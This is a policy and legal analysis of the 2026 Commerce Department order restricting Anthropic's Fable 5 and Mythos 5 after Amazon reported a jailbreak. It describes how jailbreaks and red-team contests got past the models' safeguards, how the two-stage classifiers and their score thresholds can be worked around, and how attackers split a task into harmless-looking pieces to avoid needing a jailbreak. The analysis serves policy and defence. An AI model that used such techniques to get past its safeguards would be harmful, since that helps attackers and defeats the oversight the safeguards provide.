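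The June order restricted the use of a running model, so text is the most relevant category. A rule requiring official permission before speaking or publishing is a prior restraint. Courts presume that a classic prior restraint, such as a ban on publishing a piece of research, is unconstitutional unless the government can show a direct, immediate and irreparable threat. Mark and Scher classify limits on API access as administrative prior restraints, a milder category that courts are more likely to accept if the licensing procedure has proper safeguards.

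They expected that an approval system for AI models would pass that test because it would include such safeguards. The June order had few of them. Lutnick did not explain what Anthropic would have to prove to get a licence, and he gave no facts that the company could dispute. The Ninth Circuit judges in *Bernstein* objected to similarly broad discretion in the encryption rules, though their opinion was withdrawn and is not binding.

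The government would answer that it was controlling what Fable 5 can do, not the ideas it expresses. That argument is serious when applied to attack code, because most people who want such code want to run it. It is much less convincing for the translations, essays and legal drafts that the order also stopped. Foreigners outside the United States generally cannot claim First Amendment rights, so a Canadian in Ohio would have a better case than one in Toronto.

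Courts have not settled these questions for AI models. In *A First Amendment Approach to Regulating AI Model Weights* (October 2026), Vagle argues that it is unclear whether weights are speech, but that the government should still build First Amendment protections into any licensing system.

### Questions from Congress

On 18 June, House Democrats Sam Liccardo and Ted Lieu and House Republicans Jay Obernolte and Scott Franklin sent Lutnick 12 questions about the order. Their letter, *Recent Application of Export Administration Regulations* (Office of Rep. Liccardo, 2026), asked for an answer by 26 June and offered a classified meeting if necessary.

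The members wanted to know the factual basis for the military-intelligence finding and who had done the technical tests. They asked whether other companies' models had the same capability, including models with public weights, and whether Commerce had tested them all against one standard. They also asked whether Anthropic had been given the facts and a chance to fix the problem, and who in the administration would decide when the model could return.

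One of their legal questions cites the wrong provision. It gives section 4817(b)(2)(B) as the source of the interagency and public notice steps, but those steps are in subsection (a), and the cited paragraph directs the Secretary to consider countries and users. Because of this error, a careful official could have answered the question as written without addressing the stronger objection behind it.

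Lutnick eased the restrictions on Mythos 5 on the day of the members' deadline, but there seems to have been no public reply to their letter. Kessler answered a few of the same questions in July, at a House Foreign Affairs Committee hearing on his bureau's budget. Pramila Jayapal, a Democrat, asked about reports that a call from Amazon's chief executive had led to the order. Kessler would not confirm or deny the call. "It wasn't based on a phone call," he said. "It was based on our evaluation of the risks."

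When Jayapal asked whether BIS had done that evaluation itself, Kessler replied that another part of Commerce, the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, is responsible for such work. He did not say what the center had found in Fable 5 or how bad a result would have to be to justify another letter.

Gregory Meeks, the committee's senior Democrat, complained that the administration was making major policy through private letters to individual companies. Keith Self, a Republican, questioned whether Congress should scrutinise the bureau's policies before paying for more enforcement. Kessler said he expected more rules on the release of frontier models but did not think more regulation "equates to more national security".

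### How far a court can review the order

People who challenge a federal agency's decision usually rely on the Administrative Procedure Act, which requires agencies to consult the public before making most rules and lets courts set aside decisions that are unlawful or arbitrary. An agency that could not explain why it had restricted Fable 5 but not a rival model with the same capabilities would have difficulty defending the restriction under that standard.

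Congress exempted export controls from most of the Act. Section 4821 of title 50 (U.S. Code, *Administrative procedure*, 2024) removes the consultation requirement and the normal right to judicial review, apart from two listed exceptions. According to the National Academies, the Export Administration Act of 1979 also shielded Commerce's decisions from this kind of review.

The exemption from the Administrative Procedure Act does not remove the notice and comment period for emerging technologies, because section 4817 itself requires it.

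A challenger can still argue that an official exceeded the powers Congress granted, but the standard is demanding. In *Federal Express v. Department of Commerce* (2022), FedEx claimed that Commerce had exceeded its powers by penalising the company for shipments it did not know were illegal. The D.C. Circuit rejected the claim because FedEx had to show a clear and obvious breach of the statute, not just an ordinary mistake in interpreting it. A challenger can also bring constitutional claims, and courts are reluctant to assume that Congress meant to block them.

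The argument that a prompt is not an export is the most persuasive to export lawyers, but much of it comes from BIS's own regulations and advice, and judges might see a disagreement over it as an ordinary mistake. A challenger would do better to start with the plain commands in section 4817, under which Commerce may control only technology that the agencies have identified and may not control informational materials. Even after winning on both points, the challenger would have to defeat section 744.22 separately.

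### Legion's lawsuit

Legion LegalTech, a company in San Jose, California, sued the government on 23 June in the federal district court in Washington. It sells drafting and case-management tools to lawyers and had built its platform on Anthropic's models. Some of its programmers are Canadians who work from Canada, so they were among the people the order was meant to exclude, according to The Next Web's *Legion LegalTech sues US over Anthropic Fable 5 and Mythos 5 shutdown* (2026). Anthropic is not a party to the case.

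According to MLex's *Anthropic customer Legion LegalTech sues US to undo Fable 5, Mythos 5* (2026), Legion claims in its complaint that it had a contractual right to use Fable 5 and that Commerce exceeded its powers under the Export Control Reform Act, IEEPA and the Administrative Procedure Act. It also argues that the model and its answers are informational materials. Legion asked the court to cancel the order and said it would seek a preliminary injunction to stop enforcement during the case. It called the harm "immediate, irreparable, and existential" because its competitors could gain ground it would never recover.

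Section 4821 contains an exemption from the Administrative Procedure Act, so Legion's other claims probably matter more than its claim under that Act. The government could also argue that Anthropic, not Commerce, decided to cut off Legion's American staff. That argument does not work for the Canadian programmers because, on the government's own reading, Anthropic could not have served them without a licence.

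Commerce lifted the order a week after Legion sued, and no ruling appears to have been reported since. A court may well find the case moot, meaning that no live dispute remains. Legion would then have to show that the government could easily issue such an order again.

It has some evidence for that. When Lutnick let trusted partners use Mythos 5 on 26 June, he reserved the right to "reevaluate and adjust" the licence requirements, according to the Washington Examiner's *US releases Anthropic's Mythos model to companies and agencies after block* (2026). His letter of 30 June, quoted in Cybersecurity News' *U.S. Lifts Export Controls on Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5* (2026), ended the licence requirement for any "deemed export or deemed reexport" of the models, which dropped the control but kept the legal theory behind it. In July a Democratic congressman, Ami Bera, asked Kessler how the government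 could make the next developer submit a model for voluntary review. Kessler replied that companies now knew BIS had "tools at our disposal to limit the dissemination of the models".

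## Whether the reported jailbreak justified a recall

Kessler told Congress that the June order was based on an evaluation of the risks, but Commerce does not seem to have published one. Outsiders have to judge the order from second-hand accounts of Amazon's report and from tests that Anthropic mostly ran or commissioned. That evidence suggests the reported result was minor, but it is less informative about whether the same method could have unlocked something worse.

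### What Amazon's researchers found

Amazon's researchers got past Fable 5's safeguards, and the model identified several software vulnerabilities. According to Anthropic, it also wrote code showing how to exploit one of them.

Katie Moussouris, who read the report for Anthropic, described the test material in a passage that the software developer Willison (2026) quoted on his blog. The researchers tested Fable 5, Mythos and Opus on open-source code with publicly catalogued flaws and on new code in which they had planted flaws. They did part of the work by hand, and nothing in her account suggests that Fable 5 discovered a new weakness in software that people use. She told Axios that officials had reacted far more strongly than the report warranted.

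Demonstrating an exploit is also much less than carrying out an attack. A demonstration proves that a flaw is real, which defenders need to know too, but an attacker still has to find a victim running the flawed software and get past the victim's other defences.

Fortune (2026) noted that it was unclear in mid-June why Amazon had tested Fable's safeguards or when it first told Anthropic. The mtslive newsletter *Fable 5-safe-v2-final-final* argued that the example showed less familiarity with AI's cyber skills than a big technology company's security team should have.

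During the suspension, Anthropic checked whether other models could do the same things. It reported that many weaker models, three of which it named, found the same vulnerabilities, and that every model it tested reproduced the exploit demonstration.

| Model | Developer | Found the same vulnerabilities | Reproduced the exploit demonstration |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | Anthropic | Not stated | Yes |
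| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | Anthropic | Not stated | Yes |
| Claude Opus 4.6 and 4.7 | Anthropic | Not stated | Yes |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | Anthropic | Yes | Yes |
| GPT-5.4 | OpenAI | Not stated | Yes |
| GPT-5.5 | OpenAI | Yes | Yes |
| Kimi K2.7 | Moonshot | Yes | Yes |

Haiku 4.5 is the most telling entry, since it came from Anthropic's weakest tier and stayed on sale throughout the suspension.

Anthropic ran this comparison while it was trying to get its own product back on the market. It did not say how many attempts each model needed, how much the testers helped, or whether the other models' safeguards were on. But Amazon and the government both had the report and could have repeated the comparison, and neither seems to have published a different result.

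More importantly, Anthropic compared only the outputs in Amazon's report. The network under Fable 5 can do much more than find catalogued flaws. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Fable 5 and Mythos 5 describes a test in which a model tries to turn crashes in the Firefox browser into working exploits. With its safeguards off, Mythos 5 succeeded in 88.4% of trials and Opus 4.8 in 8.8%. To learn how dangerous the jailbreak was, someone would have to try it on problems of that difficulty and see whether Fable 5 answered. Anthropic says the technique exposed no capability unique to Mythos, but has not described such a test.

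### The government's view and the outside tests

CyberScoop reported the government's reasoning that if researchers in the United States could jailbreak Fable 5, foreign adversaries could too. This is a fair point about who could get access, but it does not address what they would gain. *Governing Jailbreak Incidents* (2026), from the Washington think tank CNAS, quotes officials as saying that the warning came from a "highly credible trusted partner", which describes the source but not the severity of the finding.

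Officials may have known more than Anthropic did. CNAS writes that researchers at Amazon and several other companies had jailbroken the model, and CyberScoop mentions a separate security researcher. If the other companies or this researcher had their own findings, Anthropic's comparison covers only Amazon's. Any such findings do not appear to be public.

Fortune reported that Amodei told officials at the time that the bypass was narrow, and Axios reported that his Anthropic colleagues said other models could achieve the same thing. An official with Amazon's test files could probably have checked the claim about other models on GPT-5.5 in an afternoon.

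Commerce's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) later examined both the original safeguards and the revised ones. According to Anthropic, CAISI's researchers agreed that they were "extraordinarily strong", but CAISI does not seem to have published its results. Resilient Cyber's *Do We Need a CVSS for AI Jailbreaks?* credits CAISI with independently verifying how often the new classifier works, which is more than Anthropic claimed. If Anthropic summarised the verdict correctly, Commerce's own testers thought highly of the safeguards whose failure had prompted the recall. The verdict and the recall could both be right, since strong safeguards can still have one serious weakness, but Commerce has not shown that the reported jailbreak revealed one.

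Before the launch, testers at Britain's AI Security Institute took a few hours to find a jailbreak that got Fable 5 to answer single questions about finding and exploiting flaws. After about two more days, they could sometimes get it to carry out several steps of a malicious task, though not reliably the whole of a long one. The institute called these interim results from a compressed testing period. Anthropic published them on 9 June, three days before the order, so anyone in Washington could have read about them by then. This jailbreak was arguably more worrying than Amazon's, because it got the model to answer questions about exploitation and do some autonomous work.

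Other testers had much less success. A public contest offering rewards for jailbreaks drew about 100,000 attempts, which produced two jailbreaks for particular tasks and no universal one. Contestants attacked Opus 4.8 with safeguards similar to Fable 5's, and they could not automate their attacks. A private contest on Fable 5 itself drew 2,000 submissions, none of which succeeded. Trajectory Labs, a testing company, did exploit a Firefox flaw using Opus 4.8 with Fable-like safeguards, after spending five days adapting an earlier method. Anthropic organised or commissioned these tests and published the results itself.

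### How Anthropic tunes the classifiers

Fable 5's cyber classifiers work in two stages. A probe monitors the network's internal activity during each request and flags anything suspicious. A separate language model then examines the flagged conversation, and its output and the probe's result together determine whether to block it.

In a post published after Fable 5 returned, Anthropic sorted cyber requests into four categories. "Dual use" means useful to both attackers and defenders.

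| Category | Examples | Intended treatment on Fable 5 |
|---|---|---|
| Prohibited use | Ransomware; sabotage of power or water systems; writing malware | Block |
| High-risk dual use | Testing a network by breaking into it; writing exploits; finding flaws that other widely available models miss | Block |
| Low-risk dual use | Finding flaws that other tools can already find; scanning public systems | Allow many requests but block a large share |
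| Benign use | Secure coding; repairing known flaws; responding to an attack | Allow, apart from false alarms |

Searching code for flaws can fall into either dual-use category, depending on what other models can find. A classifier cannot easily determine whether GPT-5.5 would have found the same flaw, so Anthropic makes it err on the side of blocking. Anthropic uses the term "safety margin" for the probably harmless requests it blocks, and it made this margin wider for Fable 5 than for any earlier model.

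Suppose a classifier scores each request from 0 to 100, and dangerous requests score 70 or more. The developer blocks everything that scores 40 or more, which leaves a margin between 40 and 70. A jailbreak that lowers scores by 20 points moves a harmless request from 50 to 30, so the model answers it. The same jailbreak moves a dangerous request from 90 to 70, which the classifier still blocks. To get that request through, a jailbreak would have to lower its score by more than 50 points.

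Anthropic says Amazon's jailbreak unlocked only harmless requests that the model had blocked as a precaution. If so, the company's caution helped create the incident, because researchers can unblock any harmless request that a developer blocks and report it as a jailbreak. Amazon would have found no jailbreak of this kind if the developer had allowed all searches of source code from the start.

Anthropic retrained the classifier during the suspension, and the new version blocks the reported technique in over 99% of cases. A patient attacker could still get through by trying repeatedly. If each attempt had an independent 1% chance of success, the probability of at least one success in 100 attempts would be 1 − 0.99¹⁰⁰, or about 63%. Real attempts are not independent, and Anthropic also looks for patterns of misuse afterwards. Anthropic says that what occasionally gets through lacks the detail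 a cyberattacker would need.

The new classifier flags more harmless requests from ordinary programmers during routine coding and debugging. The classifiers could also flag people who were only reading about the subject. When Resilient Cyber's author asked Fable 5 for recent research on jailbreaks, the system switched him to Opus 4.8.

Anthropic later loosened its restrictions. The *System Card* (2026) for Fable 5.1, dated 1 September, explains that the model may search source code for vulnerabilities for any user, but not compiled programs, where attackers benefit more. In one outside test, an automated attacker got Fable 5.1 to identify known flaws and sometimes to write inputs demonstrating them. Anthropic did not count this as a failure, because its policy now permits both. Within three months, the company was openly offering the public much of what Amazon had reported as a jailbreak.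 In October, Anthropic's *Expanding the Cyber Verification Program* (2026) said that its public models otherwise still "block most cyber work".

### Four possible thresholds for a recall

A government could recall a model over any jailbreak, only over a universal one, only over one that gives attackers more than they can already get, or only after somebody has caused harm.

The administration seems to have come close to applying the strictest of these rules in June. Fortune reported that it demanded that Anthropic either fix the jailbreak or withdraw the models, which also supports Sacks's claim that officials offered a choice. But given what the British testers had found, a rule against any jailbreak would have kept Fable 5 from being released at all, and it would have removed Opus 4.8 as well. Resilient Cyber describes a proof, published in June by Apostol Vassilev of the National Institute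 of Standards and Technology, that no finite set of guardrails can stop every hostile prompt. The proof does not show how hard it is to find a working prompt, which is what matters in practice. If no model can meet the rule, officials can choose which models to enforce it against. The rule also gives companies a reason to block fewer requests and to stop looking for jailbreaks.

A rule limited to universal jailbreaks would have left Fable 5 on sale, since Anthropic wrote on 30 June that nobody had found one for the model. In April, the British institute found a universal jailbreak for OpenAI's GPT-5.5 within six hours, according to CNAS. Under the same rule, OpenAI would have had to fix the vulnerability or withdraw the model.

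A jailbreak's breadth is a poor guide to its danger, though. A universal jailbreak of a weak model may give attackers nothing useful, while a narrow one could expose a single flaw in the software that runs a power grid. Attackers can also avoid the need for a jailbreak by splitting a task into parts that look harmless. Anthropic reports that Trajectory Labs did this with Fable 5.1 and obtained an exploit in four sessions, using a second, weaker model for the critical steps. Anthropic expects that weaker models could have produced comparable results without Fable 5.1.

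Anthropic prefers to judge a jailbreak by capability gain, meaning how much it lets a user do beyond what other available tools already allow. To justify a recall on this basis, Commerce would have had to show that the jailbroken Fable 5 did something GPT-5.5 or Opus 4.8 could not do, or that it let users do the same thing with far less time and skill. Anthropic's comparison suggests otherwise.

Each new model raises the level of what is "already available", so the danger to the public could grow over time without any single jailbreak counting as a capability gain. Two developers that released equally dangerous models in the same week could each cite the other's model as evidence that their own added no danger. The measured gain also depends on which problems the testers choose, because easy ones make every model look alike. Even so, capability gain comes closest to measuring what a recall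 can change, which is the difference between having this model and having the next best alternative.

If the government had waited for observed harm, a recall would have required evidence that someone had used the jailbreak in an attack. No such evidence is public, apart from the reported suspicion about a Chinese-linked group. Evidence of harm is hard to dispute, but it comes after the damage, and a recall can't take back code the model has already written for an attacker. Investigators may also struggle to tell which model the attacker used, though a developer that stores its users' requests can search them. It is therefore better to treat observed harm as a reason to act immediately than to require it before taking any action.

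The public evidence justifies the June order only under a rule that any jailbreak warrants a recall. Commerce did not apply that rule to Opus 4.8 or GPT-5.5.

### The Cyber Jailbreak Severity scale

On the day Commerce lifted the controls, Anthropic proposed a scale for rating jailbreaks, and it published a draft within days. It was working on the scale with Amazon, Microsoft, Google and other Glasswing partners. The Cyber Jailbreak Severity (CJS) scale has five levels: CJS-0 (none, or "informational"), CJS-1 (low), CJS-2 (medium), CJS-3 (high) and CJS-4 (critical). Anthropic intends each level to be several times more serious than the one below.

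Assessors score a jailbreak on four axes and add up the scores to get a provisional level. If capability gain is zero, scoring stops and the jailbreak gets CJS-0, however easy or widespread it is. Otherwise, assessors can raise the provisional level if the formula understates the danger, but they cannot lower it. *Anthropic widens Fable 5 safeguards & rates jailbreaks* (Mitchell, 2026) gives examples from both ends of the scale: a publicly shared prompt that disables a model's safety behaviour across many kinds of attack gets CJS-4, and a database attack copied from common tutorials gets CJS-0.

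Anthropic's main worked example uses Log4Shell, a flaw in the free software library Log4j. *Unraveling Log4Shell* (2025) recounts that the flaw became public in December 2021 and received the maximum severity rating. Anthropic imagines a jailbroken model that finds the flaw at different dates. The table also assumes that the jailbreak works only on this flaw and that the person who discovered the jailbreak has kept it secret.

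| Axis | What it measures | December 2021 | Today |
|---|---|---|---|
| Capability gain | How far the attacker gets beyond existing tools | High, since no other tool finds the flaw | 0, since every scanner finds it |
| Breadth | How many distinct tasks the technique works on | 0 | Not scored |
| Ease of weaponisation | How little human effort an attack takes | Depends on how much of the attack the model writes | Not scored |
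| Discoverability | How easily an attacker can get the technique | 0 | Not scored |
| Result | | Above CJS-0, and assessors could raise it | CJS-0 |

The model does the same thing at both dates, but the score changes because the rest of the world has caught up. The floor is useful in the 2021 column because two zeros would otherwise pull the total down. Anthropic lists a new, hard-to-find critical flaw in widely used software as a reason to raise the level, even when the technique is narrow.

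According to Anthropic's evidence, weaker models found the same flaws and wrote the same demonstration, so the June finding scores zero for capability gain. That score makes it CJS-0, regardless of how it scores on the other axes.

A small disagreement over that first score would change the result considerably. Suppose an assessor decided that Fable 5 found the flaws somewhat more reliably than the alternatives and scored the gain as 1. The jailbreak worked on several flaws, so it would score above zero for breadth. Press coverage made the technique public within days, so it would get the maximum score for discoverability. Anthropic's officials had called it relatively simple, which helped their case in June but would raise the score for ease here, though the manual work involved would lower that score. The total would probably be well above zero. Under the zero rule, the result depends almost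 entirely on one comparison, which the developer is usually the first to run.

Anthropic began drafting this scale while it was under the order, and the scale gives the finding behind the order a severity of zero. That score is still reasonable, since there is little point in treating something as an emergency when any scanner can do it. But Resilient Cyber warns that a scale owned by the companies it rates will have the same credibility problem as software vendors grading their own flaws. Its author would prefer that an independent body own the scale, such as OWASP, a software-security organisation whose AI scoring system he helped create.

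He also draws a lesson from the Common Vulnerability Scoring System, the long-established scale on which Anthropic modelled its own. That scale rates how bad a flaw could be in theory but does not account for whether anyone is exploiting it or whether the affected system is exposed. For that reason, the US cybersecurity agency has stopped using the scores to set repair deadlines. The seriousness of a jailbreak also depends on context, and is far greater in a model that can control live infrastructure than in a customer-service chatbot.

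CNAS proposed a rival test four days before Anthropic published its outline. CAISI and the National Security Agency would reproduce each reported jailbreak and try it on models from across the industry. Three of the test's axes resemble Anthropic's, but it adds depth, which measures whether a jailbreak works for one answer, a whole conversation or a long autonomous task. This distinction matters for the British jailbreak of Fable 5, which worked well on single questions but much less reliably on long tasks. CNAS also ties the assessment to a range of responses, from patching the jailbreak to limiting access to users with verified identities to cutting off the public. The government had no such assessment in June, and the public lost access within hours.

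### Whether suspending one tier lowers the risk

The suspension probably made no difference for the flaws described in Amazon's report, because an attacker could have used any model in Anthropic's comparison, including three from other companies.

The suspension may even have pushed some misuse towards models with weaker safeguards. Before launch, Anthropic used an automated attacker to test safeguards with short offensive tasks that models at the level of Opus 4.6 and 4.7 could usually complete. The attacker got Fable 5 to complete 5% of the tasks, compared with 57% for Opus 4.8 and 73% for Opus 4.7 with their default safeguards. The suspension therefore removed the model that best resisted misuse on tasks of this difficulty, while both Opus models stayed available.

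Opus 4.8 mostly fails at harder attacks, with or without safeguards. On ExploitBench, which measures how far a model gets in exploiting flaws in the Chrome browser's JavaScript engine, Mythos 5 captured 78% of the available points, Opus 4.8 40% and GPT-5.5 34%. The British institute judged that Mythos 5 could attack a small, poorly secured company network once it was inside. A jailbreak that made all of these abilities available to the public would have given attackers capabilities they could not buy elsewhere. Suspending the top tier lowers the risk from attacks that both need the top model and get past its classifiers. Nobody has published evidence that Amazon's technique could produce such an attack.

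Open-weight models further limit the benefit of a recall. Moonshot, the Chinese developer of Kimi K2.7, usually publishes its models' weights, and no outside classifier monitors a private copy. Kimi K2.7 matched everything in Amazon's report, so recalling any American model would come too late to prevent access to that level of skill.

How far this applies to the most capable models is disputed. According to mtslive, a *Wall Street Journal* story said China had matched Anthropic in cybersecurity, and the AI analyst Zvi Mowshowitz flatly disagreed. If the newspaper was right, suspending Mythos 5 would mainly handicap defenders. If Mowshowitz was right, a suspension could provide time to repair vulnerable systems, but it would help only if somebody did the repairs, and Mythos 5 was one of the tools defenders would have wanted for that work.

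### Capability or company

The argument that officials singled out Anthropic rests partly on the models they left alone. Officials issued no order against GPT-5.5, even though it could do what Amazon reported and testers had found a universal jailbreak for it two months earlier. Fable 5 was also harder to jailbreak than Anthropic's other models. When 0DIN, a programme that pays researchers for finding weaknesses in AI systems, tried its collection of known jailbreaks, 130 worked on Opus 4.7, 91 on Opus 4.8 and 11 on Fable 5. Anthropic had also spent months fighting the Pentagon in court, although Sacks denied that this was connected to the order.

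The choice of models looks less arbitrary if officials were worried about how the underlying network could be misused. Lutnick's letter covered Mythos 5, whose cybersecurity classifiers were already off for its vetted users. A jailbreak gave those users nothing new, so Amazon's finding alone cannot explain why they lost access, but worry about the network can. Fable 5 was the only product that offered a network of that strength to the general public, and GPT-5.5 was well behind it on the published tests. On this view, a minor weakness in Fable 5's safeguards might deserve more attention than a major one in GPT-5.5's.

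That policy is coherent, and it fits the order better than the claim that this jailbreak was dangerous. Officials would have drawn the line roughly by capability, then acted when they received a warning about one company's model. But they never stated a capability threshold, and the events of April don't show whether they would have treated OpenAI the same way, because GPT-5.5 was a weaker model. A fair comparison would need a rival model as strong as Mythos 5, sold to the public, with a known jailbreak. The British institute had tested no such model by June.

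## 26 June to December 2026: the staged return and the review of later models

The Commerce Department lifted the June order in two letters, dated 26 and 30 June. On 26 June, OpenAI began a limited release of GPT-5.6, a model with similar abilities to Mythos, so its case can be compared with Anthropic's.

### Two letters in four days

Lutnick wrote the first letter after two weeks of daily talks with Anthropic. He let the company give Mythos 5, without a licence, to organisations on an attached list and to foreign employees of both those organisations and Anthropic. The list named more than 100 American institutions, including major companies and government agencies, according to Semafor's *US releases powerful Anthropic model Mythos to some US companies* (2026). Axios reported that Lutnick kept the right to change the list "at any time". He did not ease the controls on Fable 5.

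His second letter ended the licence requirement for both models and all users. Fable 5 returned worldwide in Anthropic's own products on 1 July and was to follow on the Amazon, Google and Microsoft clouds.

| Period | Who could use Mythos 5 | Who could use Fable 5 |
|---|---|---|
| 9 to 12 June | Partners that Anthropic chose | The public, worldwide |
| 12 to 26 June | No customers | No customers |
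| 26 to 30 June | Listed US organisations | No customers |
| From 1 July | US organisations with government approval | The public, worldwide |

After 30 June nobody needed a licence for Mythos 5, but only government-approved American organisations regained access, according to *Trump administration lifts restrictions on Anthropic's Claude models after cybersecurity alarm* (2026), an Associated Press story published by ABC News. Anthropic said it was still coordinating with the government to add its other partners, including foreign ones. The first trusted partners were all American, as Chatham House's *The US government’s latest U-turn on Anthropic’s Mythos sends mixed signals* (2026) pointed out, so defenders in allied countries still had to wait after the licence requirement ended.

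The public parts of the second letter did not require Anthropic to ask before adding a partner. But the company had always restricted Mythos 5, and Lutnick could bring the licence requirement back, so it had good reason to ask.

### Why Mythos 5 came back before Fable 5

Lutnick could release Mythos 5 before Fable 5 because he was choosing who could use it. With its cybersecurity classifiers off, Mythos 5 was the more dangerous of the two in the wrong hands, and ranking the models by capability would have put its release last. But officials can check a hundred or so named organisations, whereas Fable 5's safeguards have to work against anyone who opens an account.

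Lutnick wrote in the first letter that "appropriate safeguards" were in place for trusted partners, but he did not describe them. Anthropic announced a new classifier for Fable 5 but no change to Mythos 5, so the main new safeguard on Mythos 5 may have been the list of trusted partners.

Officials may have worried from the start about who was using Mythos. Semafor reported that they were concerned it had gone to partners too closely linked to China, reportedly a reference to a South Korean telecommunications company. That concern is unrelated to jailbreaks and would help explain why the June order covered Mythos 5.

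*Commerce Eased Its Block on Anthropic's Mythos, But Major Questions Remain* (Reddie, 2026) describes a wider shift from controlling weights, code and hardware to controlling who may use a model, under what conditions and for what purpose. The letter of 26 June is a clear example, since the model's capabilities were the same the day before and the day after.

A list of permitted users lets defenders keep using a powerful tool, which a recall cannot do. Oddly, from 26 June a French engineer at a listed bank could use Mythos 5 but an American security firm that was not on the list could not, even though the June order had never required a licence for Americans. A list also does not stop someone who steals a listed firm's password from using the model.

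Someone also has to choose who gets early access. The Center for American Progress, a left-leaning think tank, describes a hypothetical case in which the administration gives the Republican National Committee early access to a new model before an election, but not the Democratic National Committee. Nothing suggests that this has happened, but outsiders cannot check because they are not allowed to see the list.

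### What Anthropic promised

Bove (2026) observed in *Anthropic’s AI models are back online after a two-week government standoff* that by July the market was back where it had been before the order. The main differences were a stricter classifier on Fable 5 and a set of promises. Even on the day Commerce lifted the controls, the director of the CIA compared the most advanced models to nuclear weapons, according to Sobhan (2026) in *US lifts restrictions on Anthropic's advanced AI models*.

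Spencer Fane's *Ceasefire, Not Peace Treaty* (2026) summarises the three commitments Lutnick named in the second letter. Anthropic would look for security risks and deal with them, work with the government on protocols and standards for current and future models, and report malicious activity. Anthropic's announcement gives more detail but leaves out most of what a lawyer would want to know.

| Subject | What Anthropic has said publicly | What is not public |
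|---|---|---|
| Testing before release | Government testers get early access to models that advance the frontier in areas relevant to national security, and to their safeguards | How long testing lasts, and whether a bad result blocks the release |
| Information | Anthropic reports significant jailbreaks and misuse, shares threat reports before publishing them, and joins a government clearinghouse for software vulnerabilities | Deadlines, and what counts as significant |
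| Research | Dedicated teams and a "significant compute allocation" for government work | The amount of computing power |
| Standards | Work towards a voluntary security standard for the whole industry | Who decides whether a developer meets it |

Some of these promises continued work that Anthropic was already doing with the government. Only the classifier dealt directly with Amazon's finding. Most of the other promises concerned models that did not yet exist, so an order against two products gave the government a say in how their successors were tested.

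Lutnick wrote that Commerce could reimpose the requirement "should circumstances change or should Anthropic fail to adhere to its commitments". Spencer Fane's lawyers note that he set no criteria for doing so and promised no notice, hearing or appeal. Boeing and OpenAI were in a better position because the FAA and the Italian data-protection authority published lists of what each company had to do, whereas Anthropic can only ask Commerce whether it is satisfied.

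By September, Lutnick was satisfied with Anthropic. "They've done what we asked. They're back on the right side," he said in an interview for Axios' *Lutnick* (2026). Being "on the right side" is not a technical standard. Lutnick had addressed both letters to Tom Brown, an Anthropic co-founder, instead of Amodei, and Axios credits Brown's conversations with officials for much of the improvement in relations. It is hard to know how much the classifier mattered by comparison.

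### GPT-5.6

Two White House offices, the Office of the National Cyber Director and the one that handles science policy, asked OpenAI to give GPT-5.6 only to a small group of approved partners. *Trump administration asks OpenAI to limit next model release* (Axios, 2026) reports that this was the first time the government had asked an American AI company to restrict a model before launch. A source told Axios that officials made the request because the model had "Mythos-like" capability.

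OpenAI agreed, and on 26 June it gave the model to about 20 partners. The government approved each one individually, according to The Next Web's *OpenAI releases its most powerful AI model to just 20 partners* (2026). OpenAI's *Previewing GPT-5.6 Sol* uses softer wording, describing them as partners "whose participation has been shared with the government", which could mean only that OpenAI passed on their names. *OpenAI agrees to stagger rollout of its most powerful model* (Roytburg and Nolan, 2026) reported that OpenAI said the government had to clear customers first.

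CAISI, Commerce's testing body, then examined the model while OpenAI engineers stayed in Washington to answer questions. OpenAI released it to the public on 9 July, 13 days after the preview began. Its chief executive, Sam Altman, said the company had made "many changes" during the talks but did not say what they were (Smillie, 2026, *Altman says OpenAI made 'many changes' during talks with U.S.*), so outsiders cannot tell whether the changes made GPT-5.6 safer or what users lost because of them.

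GPT-5.6 came in three tiers: Sol, the most powerful, then Terra, then Luna, designed for speed. OpenAI released all three to the public together (Axios, *OpenAI releases GPT-5.6 and ChatGPT Work tool*, 2026), so the delay also held back the cheaper tiers. OpenAI described Terra as competitive with GPT-5.5, which anyone could already buy, so a control based on capability would have allowed Terra's release. It is unclear whether officials wanted to hold back the whole family or OpenAI preferred a single launch.

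The episode weakens the theory that officials acted in June only because the company was Anthropic. Within two weeks they had slowed down its main rival, OpenAI, even though no jailbreak of OpenAI's new model had been reported. But OpenAI had a much easier time, with no threat of criminal penalties and no customers losing a product they were using. That may be because OpenAI agreed to a request made before launch, whereas Anthropic refused one that came after its model was released.

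### The August framework

The White House completed the voluntary review framework from the June executive order by its 1 August deadline, but would not say what the framework contained or who had seen it, according to Axios' *White House finalizes AI framework behind closed doors* (2026). On 4 August officials went through the document with a few companies.

People briefed on those meetings described the main points to Axios' *Scoop* (2026):

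- The framework covers closed models, meaning those whose weights the developer keeps private, if they have state-of-the-art capabilities and pose national security risks. It defines neither condition clearly.
- The government has 30 days to review a model before release. The model stays in a high-security environment during that time, with limits on staff access and detailed logs of who uses it.
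- Officials from several agencies take part, and no single office is in charge.
- Nothing in the framework restricts an open model after its release.

Officials also encouraged companies to submit versions as close to release as possible. This makes the tests more realistic, since safeguards often change late in development, but it also means companies learn of a bad result when a delay is most expensive.

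The missing definitions matter more. Unlike a chipmaker with a published formula, a developer has to guess what "state-of-the-art" means, and most developers cannot see even that wording. Companies that were not at the briefing may decline to take part because they know too little about the scheme, according to Semafor's *White House's AI framework close-hold fuels industry concerns* (2026). Officials nevertheless told the firms at the briefing that they would hold a public event to promote the scheme.

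Excluding open models leaves a large gap in the review. Many of the best open models are Chinese, and their developers have little reason to seek Washington's approval. Joseph Hoefer, a lobbyist, told Axios that a voluntary scheme "was never going to be the right tool" for them (*What Trump's AI framework means for China*, 2026). He is right, but leaving them out still limits what a review can achieve, given what Kimi K2.7 could already do in June.

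### The withheld records

Protect Democracy, a non-profit group, sued on 1 September to obtain the framework, the legal authority behind it and the names of the companies taking part, according to its *Uncovering the Trump administration’s secret rules for AI model release* (2026). The two sides reached an agreement that month, but the government still declined to produce the key documents, according to The Information's *Trump Administration Refuses to Release Information on AI Testing Framework*.

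On 30 October the Office of the National Cyber Director said it had found 30 relevant records, totalling 60 pages, and that the law exempted every page from disclosure. Bot Mutiny's *White House Withholds All 30 Records on Its AI Pre-Release Review Framework* (2026) summarises the index that the office had to supply. One record is the framework, which is seven pages long and dated 31 July. Another is a draft of the executive order from May, the only record the government cited on its legal authority.

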